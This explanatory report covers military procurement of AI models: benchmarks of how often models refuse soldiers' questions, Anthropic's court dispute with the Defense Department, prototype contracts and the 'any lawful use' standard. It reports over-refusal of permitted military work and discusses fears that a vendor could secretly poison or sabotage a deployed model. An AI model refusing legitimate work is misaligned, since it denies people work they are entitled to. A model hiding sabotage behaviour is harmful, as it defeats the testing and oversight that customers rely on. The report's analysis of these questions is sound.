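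Anthropic has said that the department uses Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

### How often standard models refuse military questions

Whether governments need a special model depends on how often ordinary models refuse legitimate work. Two groups published measurements of this in 2026, with very different results.

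FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The main writer had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The researchers wanted questions that soldiers would realistically and commonly ask, but also ones that a model was likely to refuse. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't", and a second AI model then judged whether an answer containing one was a refusal, a deflection (a vague reply or a change of subject) or an admission that the model lacked the information. The researchers counted blank answers separately. These are some of the results, as percentages of the questions:

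| Model | Refused | Deflected | Blank | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 39.2 |
| Grok 4 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 66.7 |

Claude refused less often than most of its American rivals. But many of Sonnet's failures were blank answers, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to filters around the model, so the refusal rate alone understates how often a soldier would have received no answer.

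These numbers don't measure how often Claude refuses military questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that models were likely to refuse. On two other sets of questions, both written by AI models, Claude 4.5 Opus refused 76.8% and 29.3%. The first set included some unanswerable questions, such as one about the weaknesses of an unnamed aircraft carrier. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models and benefits if the public ones look unsuitable. They keep the veterans' questions private for national security reasons, although members of the US military and civil servants can ask to audit them. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company that all 221 requests were legitimate.

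*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation, and no model refused more than 1.7% of them. One question asked when an attack that will kill civilians may go ahead, and another asked how an ethics official should respond to a query about an officer's financial disclosure. The researchers had reviewed the questions to remove violent content so that it would not trigger the models' safety filters. Some refusals still seemed to depend on vocabulary. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, refused some questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of terms like "engage" and "hostile intent".

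A standard model will therefore usually explain the rules of war but may well refuse a soldier's more sensitive questions. The refusal rate for everyday military work is probably between the two results, which are very far apart. Neither group tested Claude Gov, so there is no public measurement of how much difference Anthropic's training made.

EdgeRunner's results suggest that Anthropic had to work on refusals separately from military knowledge. EdgeRunner trained gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, on military material. The original model refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions, and the military version still refused 96.7%.

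### What Anthropic can see and change after delivery

The best evidence on Anthropic's access comes from its lawsuit over the Defense Department's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. On March 17, 2026, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a declaration three days later that "Anthropic has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working," as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). He also denied that the company could change how Claude functions or cut off access once the military was running it.

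Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the court believing him. But the Defense Department controls the networks in question and did not show the court any hidden connection, though it had good reason to if it could find one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's evidence unrebutted and noted that the government had relied on Ramasamy's account of how the department tests models. In his next declaration, dated March 24, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". In August 2026 the court concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" any backdoor access to its technology once a national security system is running it.

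Anthropic made the same argument to the federal appeals court in Washington, where it was fighting a parallel case. In its opening brief, filed on April 22, it denied having any "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). The brief was part of a 96-page filing that addressed some of the court's questions, according to Newsday.

Because Anthropic trains each new model, the government still worried that the company could "poison" the next version by hiding unwanted behavior in it before delivery. At a hearing in May, appeals court judge Gregory Katsas thought it hardly mattered whether the danger lay in the current model or a future one. He expected AI to be "totally different" within three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas and another judge, Neomi Rao, also raised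 the department's concern that Claude is opaque.

The district court answered that the department tests every model before using it and had not explained why its tests would miss such tampering. That criticism is fair, but testers can try only a small fraction of the prompts a model will eventually receive, so they could miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. This limitation applies to every lab's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

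Withholding updates is also Anthropic's only practical means of pressure, though a slow one, because a model without updates keeps working and only gradually falls behind its rivals. In April 2026 the department was still using Claude under older terms and was not receiving the latest updates, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Terms that Anthropic cannot check

The facts that helped Anthropic in court also make its usage policy harder to enforce. Anthropic has no way to switch off Claude in the middle of an operation, so it can neither sabotage an operation nor stop one that its policy forbids. It also does not see the prompts or the risk scores on Claude Gov, so it would not know that its terms had been broken unless someone told it. Even then, it could only complain to the department or the contractor, go to court, or decline to supply the next model. OpenAI says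 it kept more control over its own models on classified networks.

US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, used Claude during strikes in the war with Iran for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which generates targets, ranks them by importance and helps match weapons to them. Anthropic's public policy forbids software for targeting and battlefield management, so either the department's special terms were much more permissive than that policy, or the department was breaking them.

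On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US strikes, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 120 children. Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what part Claude had played: "We don't know exactly how these models were used." There is no public evidence that Claude helped select the school.

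Amodei nevertheless maintained that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International USA quoted him as saying "a human made that final call, not Claude." The Next Web rightly objected that someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether the principle was obeyed. Amodei may have had good general reasons to think that officers approve Maven's targets, and he qualified his claim with "I think" in the Bloomberg interview. But he was relying on the department's procedures and had no record showing whether they were followed in this strike.

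Anthropic does sometimes hear about particular operations. Michael told the district court that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor that supports the department's operations, had questioned one use of Claude. Amodei later confirmed to the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and there is no evidence that the company tried to stop it. Such informal contact is a poor substitute for monitoring, because it depends on a contractor choosing to talk about a customer's secret work.

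Compliance would be hard to judge even with better information. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers may have been reviewing targets at once, so the average does not prove that anyone rushed. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, warned that at such speeds human approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, worried that adding Claude to the system could dilute human judgment. Anthropic's red line forbids lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, but the company would need the department's logs to find out how much oversight a given target received.

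## The Pentagon prototype agreements of July 2025

Until the summer of 2025, the Defense Department got Claude through contractors such as Palantir. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces, then signed prototype agreements directly with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. CDAO (2025) announced that the awards would help it develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model works through a multi-step task by itself, for uses ranging from combat and intelligence to office administration.

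### A $200 million ceiling and a $2 million commitment

All four agreements became known as $200 million deals, partly because of headlines like *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025). In the text of that announcement, Kelly more precisely called it a "$200 million-ceiling contract".

A ceiling is the most the department can spend under an agreement, and an obligation is money it has legally committed. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), a daily list of awards, lists an initial obligation of $1,999,998 each for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, apparently the name under which xAI signed. OpenAI's agreement started with the same amount. The department had therefore committed about $8 million in total, or 1% of the four ceilings combined. NBC News reported that any further spending depended on how each partnership went.

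HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a contract database's entry for OpenAI's agreement, shows that by March 31, 2026 the department had extended the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the value by only one dollar. By then, OpenAI had agreed to put its models on classified networks. Either the department was paying for that work in some other way, or it had not yet committed the money.

These are small sums for the labs. The full $200 million would equal only 2% of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI claimed (Breaking Defense, 2025), and the first $2 million equals 0.02%. The agreements were probably worth more to the companies as a way to win later defense business, which this type of contract makes easier.

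### How an "other transaction" works

Congress first allowed other transactions in 1989 for research at DARPA, and later extended them to prototypes and production across the Defense Department. They can attract companies that dislike the cost and complexity of ordinary defense contracts, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The department committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024.

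The project must first count as a prototype. The legal definition includes a "novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", which describes adapting Claude or Gemini for the military quite well. The project must also meet one of four conditions, such as significant work by a "nontraditional" contractor, loosely a company that doesn't usually sell to the government. That category is broad enough that GAO lists Microsoft as nontraditional among the largest recipients.

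The two sides then negotiate from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, does not apply, so the agreement includes its standard clauses only if the parties add them. For example, OpenAI's agreement is exempt from the government's cost accounting standards, according to HigherGov. Those standards govern how a company calculates the costs it charges in many large defense contracts.

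Under an other transaction, a lab also does not have the usual duty to keep working during a dispute unless it agreed to it. This could matter a good deal if a lab objects to how the military uses its model. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's legal analysis of the department's AI contracts, says that contracts between private companies seldom impose that duty. The passages of the July agreements that The Intercept has quoted do not cover disputes, so it is unclear whether any of the four labs could stop work over a breach.

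If the department chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the department can move to production without holding another competition. For example, if Google built a tool that helped one command plan its supply flights, the department could buy it for every command without inviting Anthropic or OpenAI to bid. It could use either a second other-transaction agreement or an ordinary contract. Such follow-on deals can have very high spending ceilings. The Army's production agreement with Microsoft for a modified augmented-reality headset had an original ceiling of $21.9 billion, but the headset ran into technical problems. By April 2025 the Army had committed only about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition.

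It is hard to tell how much competition there was for the AI agreements. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, the entry for xAI's agreement, lists it as openly competed but doesn't give the number of bidders. Glenn Parham, who helped negotiate AI deals at CDAO until March 2025, told NBC News that nobody there had held discussions with xAI by the time he left, although planning had begun under the Biden administration. The four months between his departure and the awards may have been long enough for xAI to compete.

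The department may not need a separate production deal for AI models. A missile prototype has to be manufactured in quantity before thousands of soldiers can use it, but a lab can supply a model to more people by opening more accounts. In 2026 the department amended OpenAI's prototype agreement to cover classified networks. That February, OpenAI said in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that adding its chatbot to a military platform with 3 million users built partly on the pilot.

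The Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal 2024, but GAO found that it had no reliable way to track which of them led to ordinary production contracts. For a report to Congress on fiscal 2023, officials counted by hand and listed 48 such contracts, but GAO found that only seven belonged on the list. The officials thought some of the mistakes might have happened because they accidentally left a data field out of their request. The department agreed to develop a proper tracking process.

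GAO also examined 18 weapons programs that had started with prototype agreements. Ten had moved or planned to move to ordinary contracts for production, partly because those contracts give officials a better view of a company's costs. None of the 18 programs was buying a language model, so the labs' agreements may develop differently.

### The terms common to all four agreements

The text of the agreements stayed secret for more than a year, until The Intercept obtained the 400 pages by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government redacted some passages, including descriptions of work it added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

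The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a 2026 amendment requested OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, but the department later told it that the amendment it received was a draft. Wording that appears in all four companies' agreements is less likely to come from a draft released by mistake.

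The agreements share a provision for exchanging information. The department may give the labs sets of test questions for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs brief the department on how their models perform and where the technology is going, and comment on its AI strategy. Google also agreed to brief the department on how adversaries use AI.

The test questions are the most useful part of this for customization. A lab that has them can see where its model fails at military work and train it to do better, even if the lab never sees a real operation. The briefings might also affect models that the public uses, because they are meant to "inform development / release of technologies", which is not limited to military versions. A lab that knows the department's plans for future AI also has an advantage over smaller rivals that don't.

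The closest thing to a customization clause is a passage on "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This implies repeated testing and adjustment but does not specify what the lab adjusts. Refinement could mean retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions or improving the software around it. The shared passages that The Intercept quotes do not mention refusals or classifiers.

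Anthropic announced that it would build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". OpenAI offered "custom models for national security" on a limited basis through its new government program. The Defense Department pilot was the program's first partnership, but OpenAI did not say that the pilot would include a custom model. Google Cloud advertised a platform on which agencies can tune models themselves, but the platform is a general product for the whole government, so it is weak evidence about the July agreement. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts.

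All four labs also agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers that their coming models might pose. The stated purpose in the contracts is to help the department "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks. If a lab expects its next model to be much better at breaking into computer networks, for example, the two sides can decide before delivery whether the military version needs more safeguards or fewer.

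Engineers and policy experts from the labs will also join officials in tabletop exercises, talking through an imagined crisis. From these, a lab could learn fairly concretely what officers want from a model and where its refusals get in their way. The labs will also run seminars for military staff, including several by Google on using AI responsibly. This training doesn't change the model, but users who know its weak points are in a way another safeguard.

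Little is publicly known about who monitors use under these agreements. None of the xAI or Google documents that The Intercept received has a section on overseeing the system. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has one, but the government blacked out all of it.

### Who owns the data and the tuned model

The contracts should settle whether a lab may train its other models on government data and who owns a model the lab has tuned for the department. The Intercept's reporting quotes no clause on either point. So much of the text is blacked out that outsiders cannot tell whether the agreements leave these questions open or the government has hidden the answers.

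Ownership of a tuned model is hard to settle because the lab spent a great deal of money on the original parameters and the department's data changed them. If the lab keeps all the rights, the department has to go back to it for every update and cannot take the tuned model to a competitor. If the department has a copy and the right to modify it, it could retrain the model to refuse less without asking the lab. A contract could also split the rights. For example, the department could keep its data and test questions while the lab keeps the parameters.

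The department has had trouble with missing rights before. As Trope recounts, GAO reported in 2006 that the Army and Air Force had struggled to change how they maintained some equipment, including C-17 and F-22 aircraft, because they had not acquired rights to the technical data. The rights the department usually seeks cover operating, maintaining and installing a system and training people to use it, but usually not upgrading it. Trope argues that for AI systems the department needs the right to make modifications and upgrades, in some cases without the original contractor. The department published a guide to acquiring rights in AI systems in August 2025, a month after the July agreements, so the guide is better evidence of what it will ask for in future than of what it got from the four labs.

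Other parts of the government are more open about such terms. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612*, for a program on AI in science, includes appendices on patent rights and data rights, with a choice between open and proprietary data, and a separate data use agreement. These are templates for research projects, and the signed versions may differ, but they show that an agency can publish its standard ownership terms even when it buys through other transactions. The Defense Department could probably do the same without revealing anything about its missions.

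### Labs as advisers on their own products

The labs say working closely with the military makes its use of AI safer. Anthropic presented its agreement partly as a chance to work with defense experts to "anticipate and mitigate potential adversarial uses of AI". OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company would keep working closely with the department to make sure it deployed the tools responsibly and safely.

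This argument has some merit. The people who train a model usually know best where it fails, and an officer who has learned that a model invents details when a report is incomplete should be more careful about relying on it to choose a target. The exercises also give a lab some idea of what the military wants to do with the model before the lab hands it over. This may be the lab's best chance to object, because it may see nothing of how the model is used once it is on a classified network, as happened with Claude Gov.

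Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the arrangement makes the labs judges of their own products. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the labs' risk forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and favored dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf considered it a conflict of interest and a subversion of democracy to let companies decide on risks with "life-or-death consequences", and wanted independent assessors to do so instead. Khlaaf also doubted that the labs were fit to design safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. But the labs reported those failures themselves, which also counts in their favor.

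The labs' conflict of interest is most obvious in the forecasting exercises. The department wants the labs to warn it about the next generation of models, which they will also be trying to sell it. A lab could easily exaggerate what a rival country's AI will soon be able to do, or play down a weakness in its own model, without anyone noticing for some time.

The harm from this depends on whether anyone else checks the models. DefenseScoop asked CDAO in 2025 whether it had vetted the four companies' models before making the awards and did not get a full answer. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than these awards had taken, and that the department had recently cut its operational testing office in half.

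The department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Such a review establishes whether a company can protect secrets, which has little to do with whether its model gives a commander good advice. The department also ran its own tests of Claude, so Anthropic is not the only one to have evaluated the model, but the court's findings about testing concern only Anthropic's models.

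Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, worries more about the labs' independence. She told The Intercept that the labs were far more closely integrated into the department's AI development than people had realized, which cast doubt on the contractual limits the labs claimed to have set. A company whose engineers spend months refining a model with officers may well find it harder to refuse their next request. Yet Anthropic, which had agreed to the same common terms as its rivals, refused a few months later to give up its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

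## The US government's demand for "any lawful use"

The demand that Anthropic refused was official policy by then. The "any lawful use" contract standard lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the lab's usage policy forbids it. The Defense Department adopted the standard for its AI contracts in January 2026. Two months later GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, proposed a similar rule for the contracts it runs for civilian agencies, then withdrew much of it.

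### The January 2026 memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the policy in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a January 9 memorandum to senior officials and commanders. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until about July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to any department contract for AI services. This would cover contracts with labs and with contractors, such as Palantir, that supply a lab's model. Hegseth did not define "lawful" or name anyone to settle disagreements about it.

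It is unclear whether the department met the deadline with a single standard clause. It could negotiate similar wording into individual agreements without waiting for one, as it did with OpenAI and Google in 2026.

Hegseth also told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. A lab that held back updates to pressure the department would therefore hurt its chances of winning the next contract.

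Thirty days is a tight schedule for a customized model. Anthropic has to train each version of Claude Gov separately, and the department then has to test it. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and it creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably behave as intended. But the department's own tests are its main protection against a faulty or sabotaged model, so rushing them could let one into use.

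In June 2026 President Trump went further in NSPM-11, a memorandum covering the national security agencies. It requires contracts to bar suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that the memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. Agency heads can grant waivers, but only for a year at a time.

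### The clause for civilian agencies

The rules for civilian purchasing began in July 2025, when Trump signed an executive order against buying models with built-in "ideological biases or social agendas". In December, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that required AI suppliers to document and disclose more and told agencies to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

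GSA added the lawful-use standard in March 2026. Its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA said this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

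Because of that exception, the rule mainly targeted the filters and other software around the model. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) concluded that the rule would affect guardrails that go beyond what the law requires. Yet GSA did value guardrails to some extent. The same draft required suppliers to report any change that materially weakened them in ways that affected lawful use, and to do so within seven days. The draft also let an agency and a supplier revise the license terms in an individual order, so a lab with enough bargaining power might have kept some of its limits.

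GSA first planned to add the clause to all new and existing contracts on its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-approved suppliers, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Industry objected strongly, and GSA extended the comment period, postponed the clause and published a much-revised draft on June 17.

The June license no longer covers "any lawful Government purpose". It is "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). For example, if an agency bought a model to summarize public comments on a proposed rule, the license would not cover screening visa applicants, even if that were lawful.

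Lawyers disagreed about whether GSA had also removed the ban on refusals. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) listed the ban among the provisions that had barely changed, and *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) also treated it as still in place. But two law firms reported that GSA had removed it: Wiley, in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), and Jenner & Block, in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

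GSA probably did remove the ban. In March, the license came with four rights, and the ban was part of the right to enter data and receive outputs. Venable's account of the June license includes the other three rights but not that one. Ramsden and Loring place the ban in paragraph (b), but passages quoted by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement show that paragraph (b) of the June draft contains definitions.

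Suppliers still have a reason to worry about refusals. In March they had to make "commercial efforts" to keep a model truthful and politically neutral, but the June draft requires them to "ensure" that it is both. Jenner & Block therefore advised contractors to check how their models handle politically and socially sensitive questions. The government can test for bias with its own benchmarks, which it may keep secret unless it takes action against the supplier over the results.

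GSA made some further changes before it began using the clause in new contracts in October 2026, so the June draft is a guide to the clause now in force but not proof of its final wording.

### Who owns the data and who may look at it

Both drafts settle questions about ownership and data use that the public parts of the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements leave open. The government owns what its staff put into a model, what the model produces, and any "custom developments", including a model fine-tuned for the government. The supplier keeps the base model but may not train it on government data, and must reserve any custom model for the government's exclusive use.

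This arrangement favors the government on paper but could be awkward in practice, because the two ownership claims overlap in a fine-tuned model. The June draft also protects suppliers from having to disclose model weights, so an agency could own a custom model without holding a copy and would depend on the lab to run it.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that "custom developments" could include a contractor's general methods, such as a library of prompts reused for many clients. The coalition wanted the government to have broad rights to use such work while the contractor kept the right to use it elsewhere. This compromise seems reasonable for generic prompts, but less so for a model trained on an agency's confidential files.

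The rules on human access matter more for monitoring. In March, GSA allowed a supplier's staff to look at government data when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to incidents, as long as they logged the access where the government could see it. The June draft requires automated controls that keep staff from viewing the data during normal operations. The coalition asked whether reviews for safety or abuse would still be possible. If they are not, a lab running a model on its own servers could still have no human reviewer able to check whether an agency was following the lab's usage policy.

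### Three meanings of the phrase

People use "any lawful use" for three different demands, and a contract can grant one without the others.

The narrowest demand is that the contract not forbid any lawful use. The lab does not promise that its model can or will do everything the law allows. If the model refuses a commander's request to plan a lawful strike, the lab has not necessarily broken the contract.

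Ramsden and Loring point out that a supplier may be unable to comply with a ban on refusals, because labs build many refusals into the model itself and a contractor that only resells the model cannot override them. GSA's March exception for retraining made compliance harder, since a model that refuses because of its training may need more training to stop. A government that wants fewer refusals generally has to pay for a customized model, as the US did with Claude Gov, or remove the refusals itself from an open-weight model.

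The third demand is that the supplier have no control after delivery, so it cannot switch off, slow down or change the model without permission. NSPM-11 is one example, and GSA's "irrevocable" license might be another. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that the word "irrevocable" could stop a supplier from suspending an agency's access if the agency misused its product, and wanted GSA to delete it.

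The cases differ on all three:

| Case | No contractual limits on use? | No refusals? | No vendor control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's March 2026 draft | Yes | Partly: bans refusals based on the supplier's policies, but requires no retraining | Partly: the license is irrevocable, but the supplier may run the model |
| GSA's June 2026 draft | No: limited to the contract's purpose | Probably not | Partly, for the same reason |
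| Claude Gov in January 2026 | No: Anthropic's two red lines remained | No, but Anthropic trained it to refuse less | Yes, on classified networks |
| OpenAI's classified agreement, as the company describes it | Mostly: all lawful purposes, with some limits | Unknown | No: OpenAI runs the safety stack |
| Llama downloaded without Meta's permission | No: the license bans military use | The holder can train refusals away | Yes |

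Anthropic and the Defense Department were thus arguing mainly about the first column, because the department already had most of what it wanted in the third. A lab in OpenAI's position can accept very broad permissions and still hope that its classifiers will block the worst uses. But if the government later demands that the lab remove those classifiers, only the broad permissions will remain.

### Should the law be the only limit?

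The main argument for the standard is that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide what the state may do. Americans can vote out a president or a member of Congress, but not the head of a lab. Congress can also ban a practice for every agency and supplier at once, whereas a lab's ban affects only its own model. Ramsden and Loring say the government has a more practical motive for banning refusals, which is to get what it paid for without a supplier's commercial or political calculations interfering. Without the standard, an officer with access to four labs' models would have to follow four sets of rules, and might learn during an operation that one of them forbids the next step.

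The law also sets limits, since the law of war protects civilians and the Constitution restricts searches. Defense One (2026) interpreted Hegseth's memorandum to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general. On this view, an unlawful strike remains unlawful whether or not a model helped to plan it, so removing the lab's own rule takes away no protection.

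Critics reply that much of this law predates what AI now makes possible. Suppose an agency buys phone location records from a data broker and uses a model to work out which of two million people attended a protest, where they work and whom they met afterwards. The agency's lawyers might conclude that it needs no warrant for records that anyone can buy. This work would have been too slow and expensive for human analysts, which protected people even where the law did not. A model removes that protection, and a contract that allows "any lawful use" adds no restriction beyond the law.

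The executive branch also decides, at least at first, what the law means. If the work is secret, courts and the people affected may never learn of it, so a mistaken legal opinion can stand for years. The June memorandum bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The ban covers only surveillance that officials already have no authority to conduct, so it adds little protection for someone whose data an agency collects under a broad reading of the law.

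Taking limits out of contracts also leaves the government to manage more of the risk itself. The legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that Hegseth's memorandum removes these limits while treating the department's own oversight as an obstacle that officials can waive. This is the most serious objection to the Pentagon's version of the standard, because the government can reasonably tell a supplier that it will do the checking only if it isn't also making its own checks easier to skip.

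The democratic argument is convincing where Congress has made a decision. If Congress has authorized a type of surveillance and set limits on it, a lab that forbids it is substituting its own judgment for that of elected legislators. If Congress has never considered the question, there is no democratic decision for the lab to override. The agency can also usually buy from another supplier, so a lab's refusal comes close to a veto only when there is no good alternative, as officials said was sometimes true of Claude in 2025.

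### Autonomous weapons as a test case

The word "lawful" can leave much undecided about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, was signed in November 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons systems does not ban them. When the department revised the directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, whose office handled policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. He called the revision "not a major policy change". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an article on a department website, also described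 the directive's core as unchanged.

The word "appropriate" leaves the department room to judge how much human control a weapon needs in each situation. For example, a drone might search an area and attack any tank it recognizes. An officer would choose the area, the hours and the type of target, but nobody would approve each strike. The department could decide that this was an appropriate level of human judgment in an empty desert but not in a town. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight might rule out the drone in both places, depending on whether choices made hours earlier count as oversight.

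The directive is also a department policy, not a law passed by Congress. A use that violated it might still be lawful, and so be allowed under an "any lawful use" contract, unless the contract named the directive as a separate condition. The department can rewrite the directive at any time. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute, so it might be able to waive parts of the directive, although he did not mention the directive in his memorandum.

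In June 2026 Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and it is unclear whether the department met it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for a modest update to the directive's definitions, which had been part of the department's dispute with Anthropic that February.

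The law could become stricter. A growing number of countries and nongovernmental organizations want lethal autonomous weapons regulated or banned internationally, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). If the United States joined a treaty that banned them, an "any lawful use" contract would no longer permit the drone, even without renegotiation. Until then, the department can loosen its own policy on human judgment without a vote in Congress or the consent of any lab that has accepted the standard.

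## Anthropic's refusal and the court rulings on it

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department began in the fall of 2025, a few months before Hegseth's January memorandum, when they were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could compromise government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one of them.

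Outsiders can follow this negotiation more closely than most because the government had to defend its decision in court and filed its entire record on the public docket, including the two sides' emails.

### What each side wanted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, traded emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Many of Amodei's objections were technical. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. It also thought that Claude, if used for mass surveillance, might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Amodei's other objection, which Anthropic repeated in its complaint, was that surveillance law had fallen behind AI.

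The ban on autonomous warfare might have been temporary, because improvements to the model could remove the technical objections. But those improvements would make the gap in surveillance law worse, because the model could search more records for less money.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides mostly disagreed about who could rule these uses out. The department did not want a supplier to have that power, while Anthropic did not want to rely on a policy the department could change.

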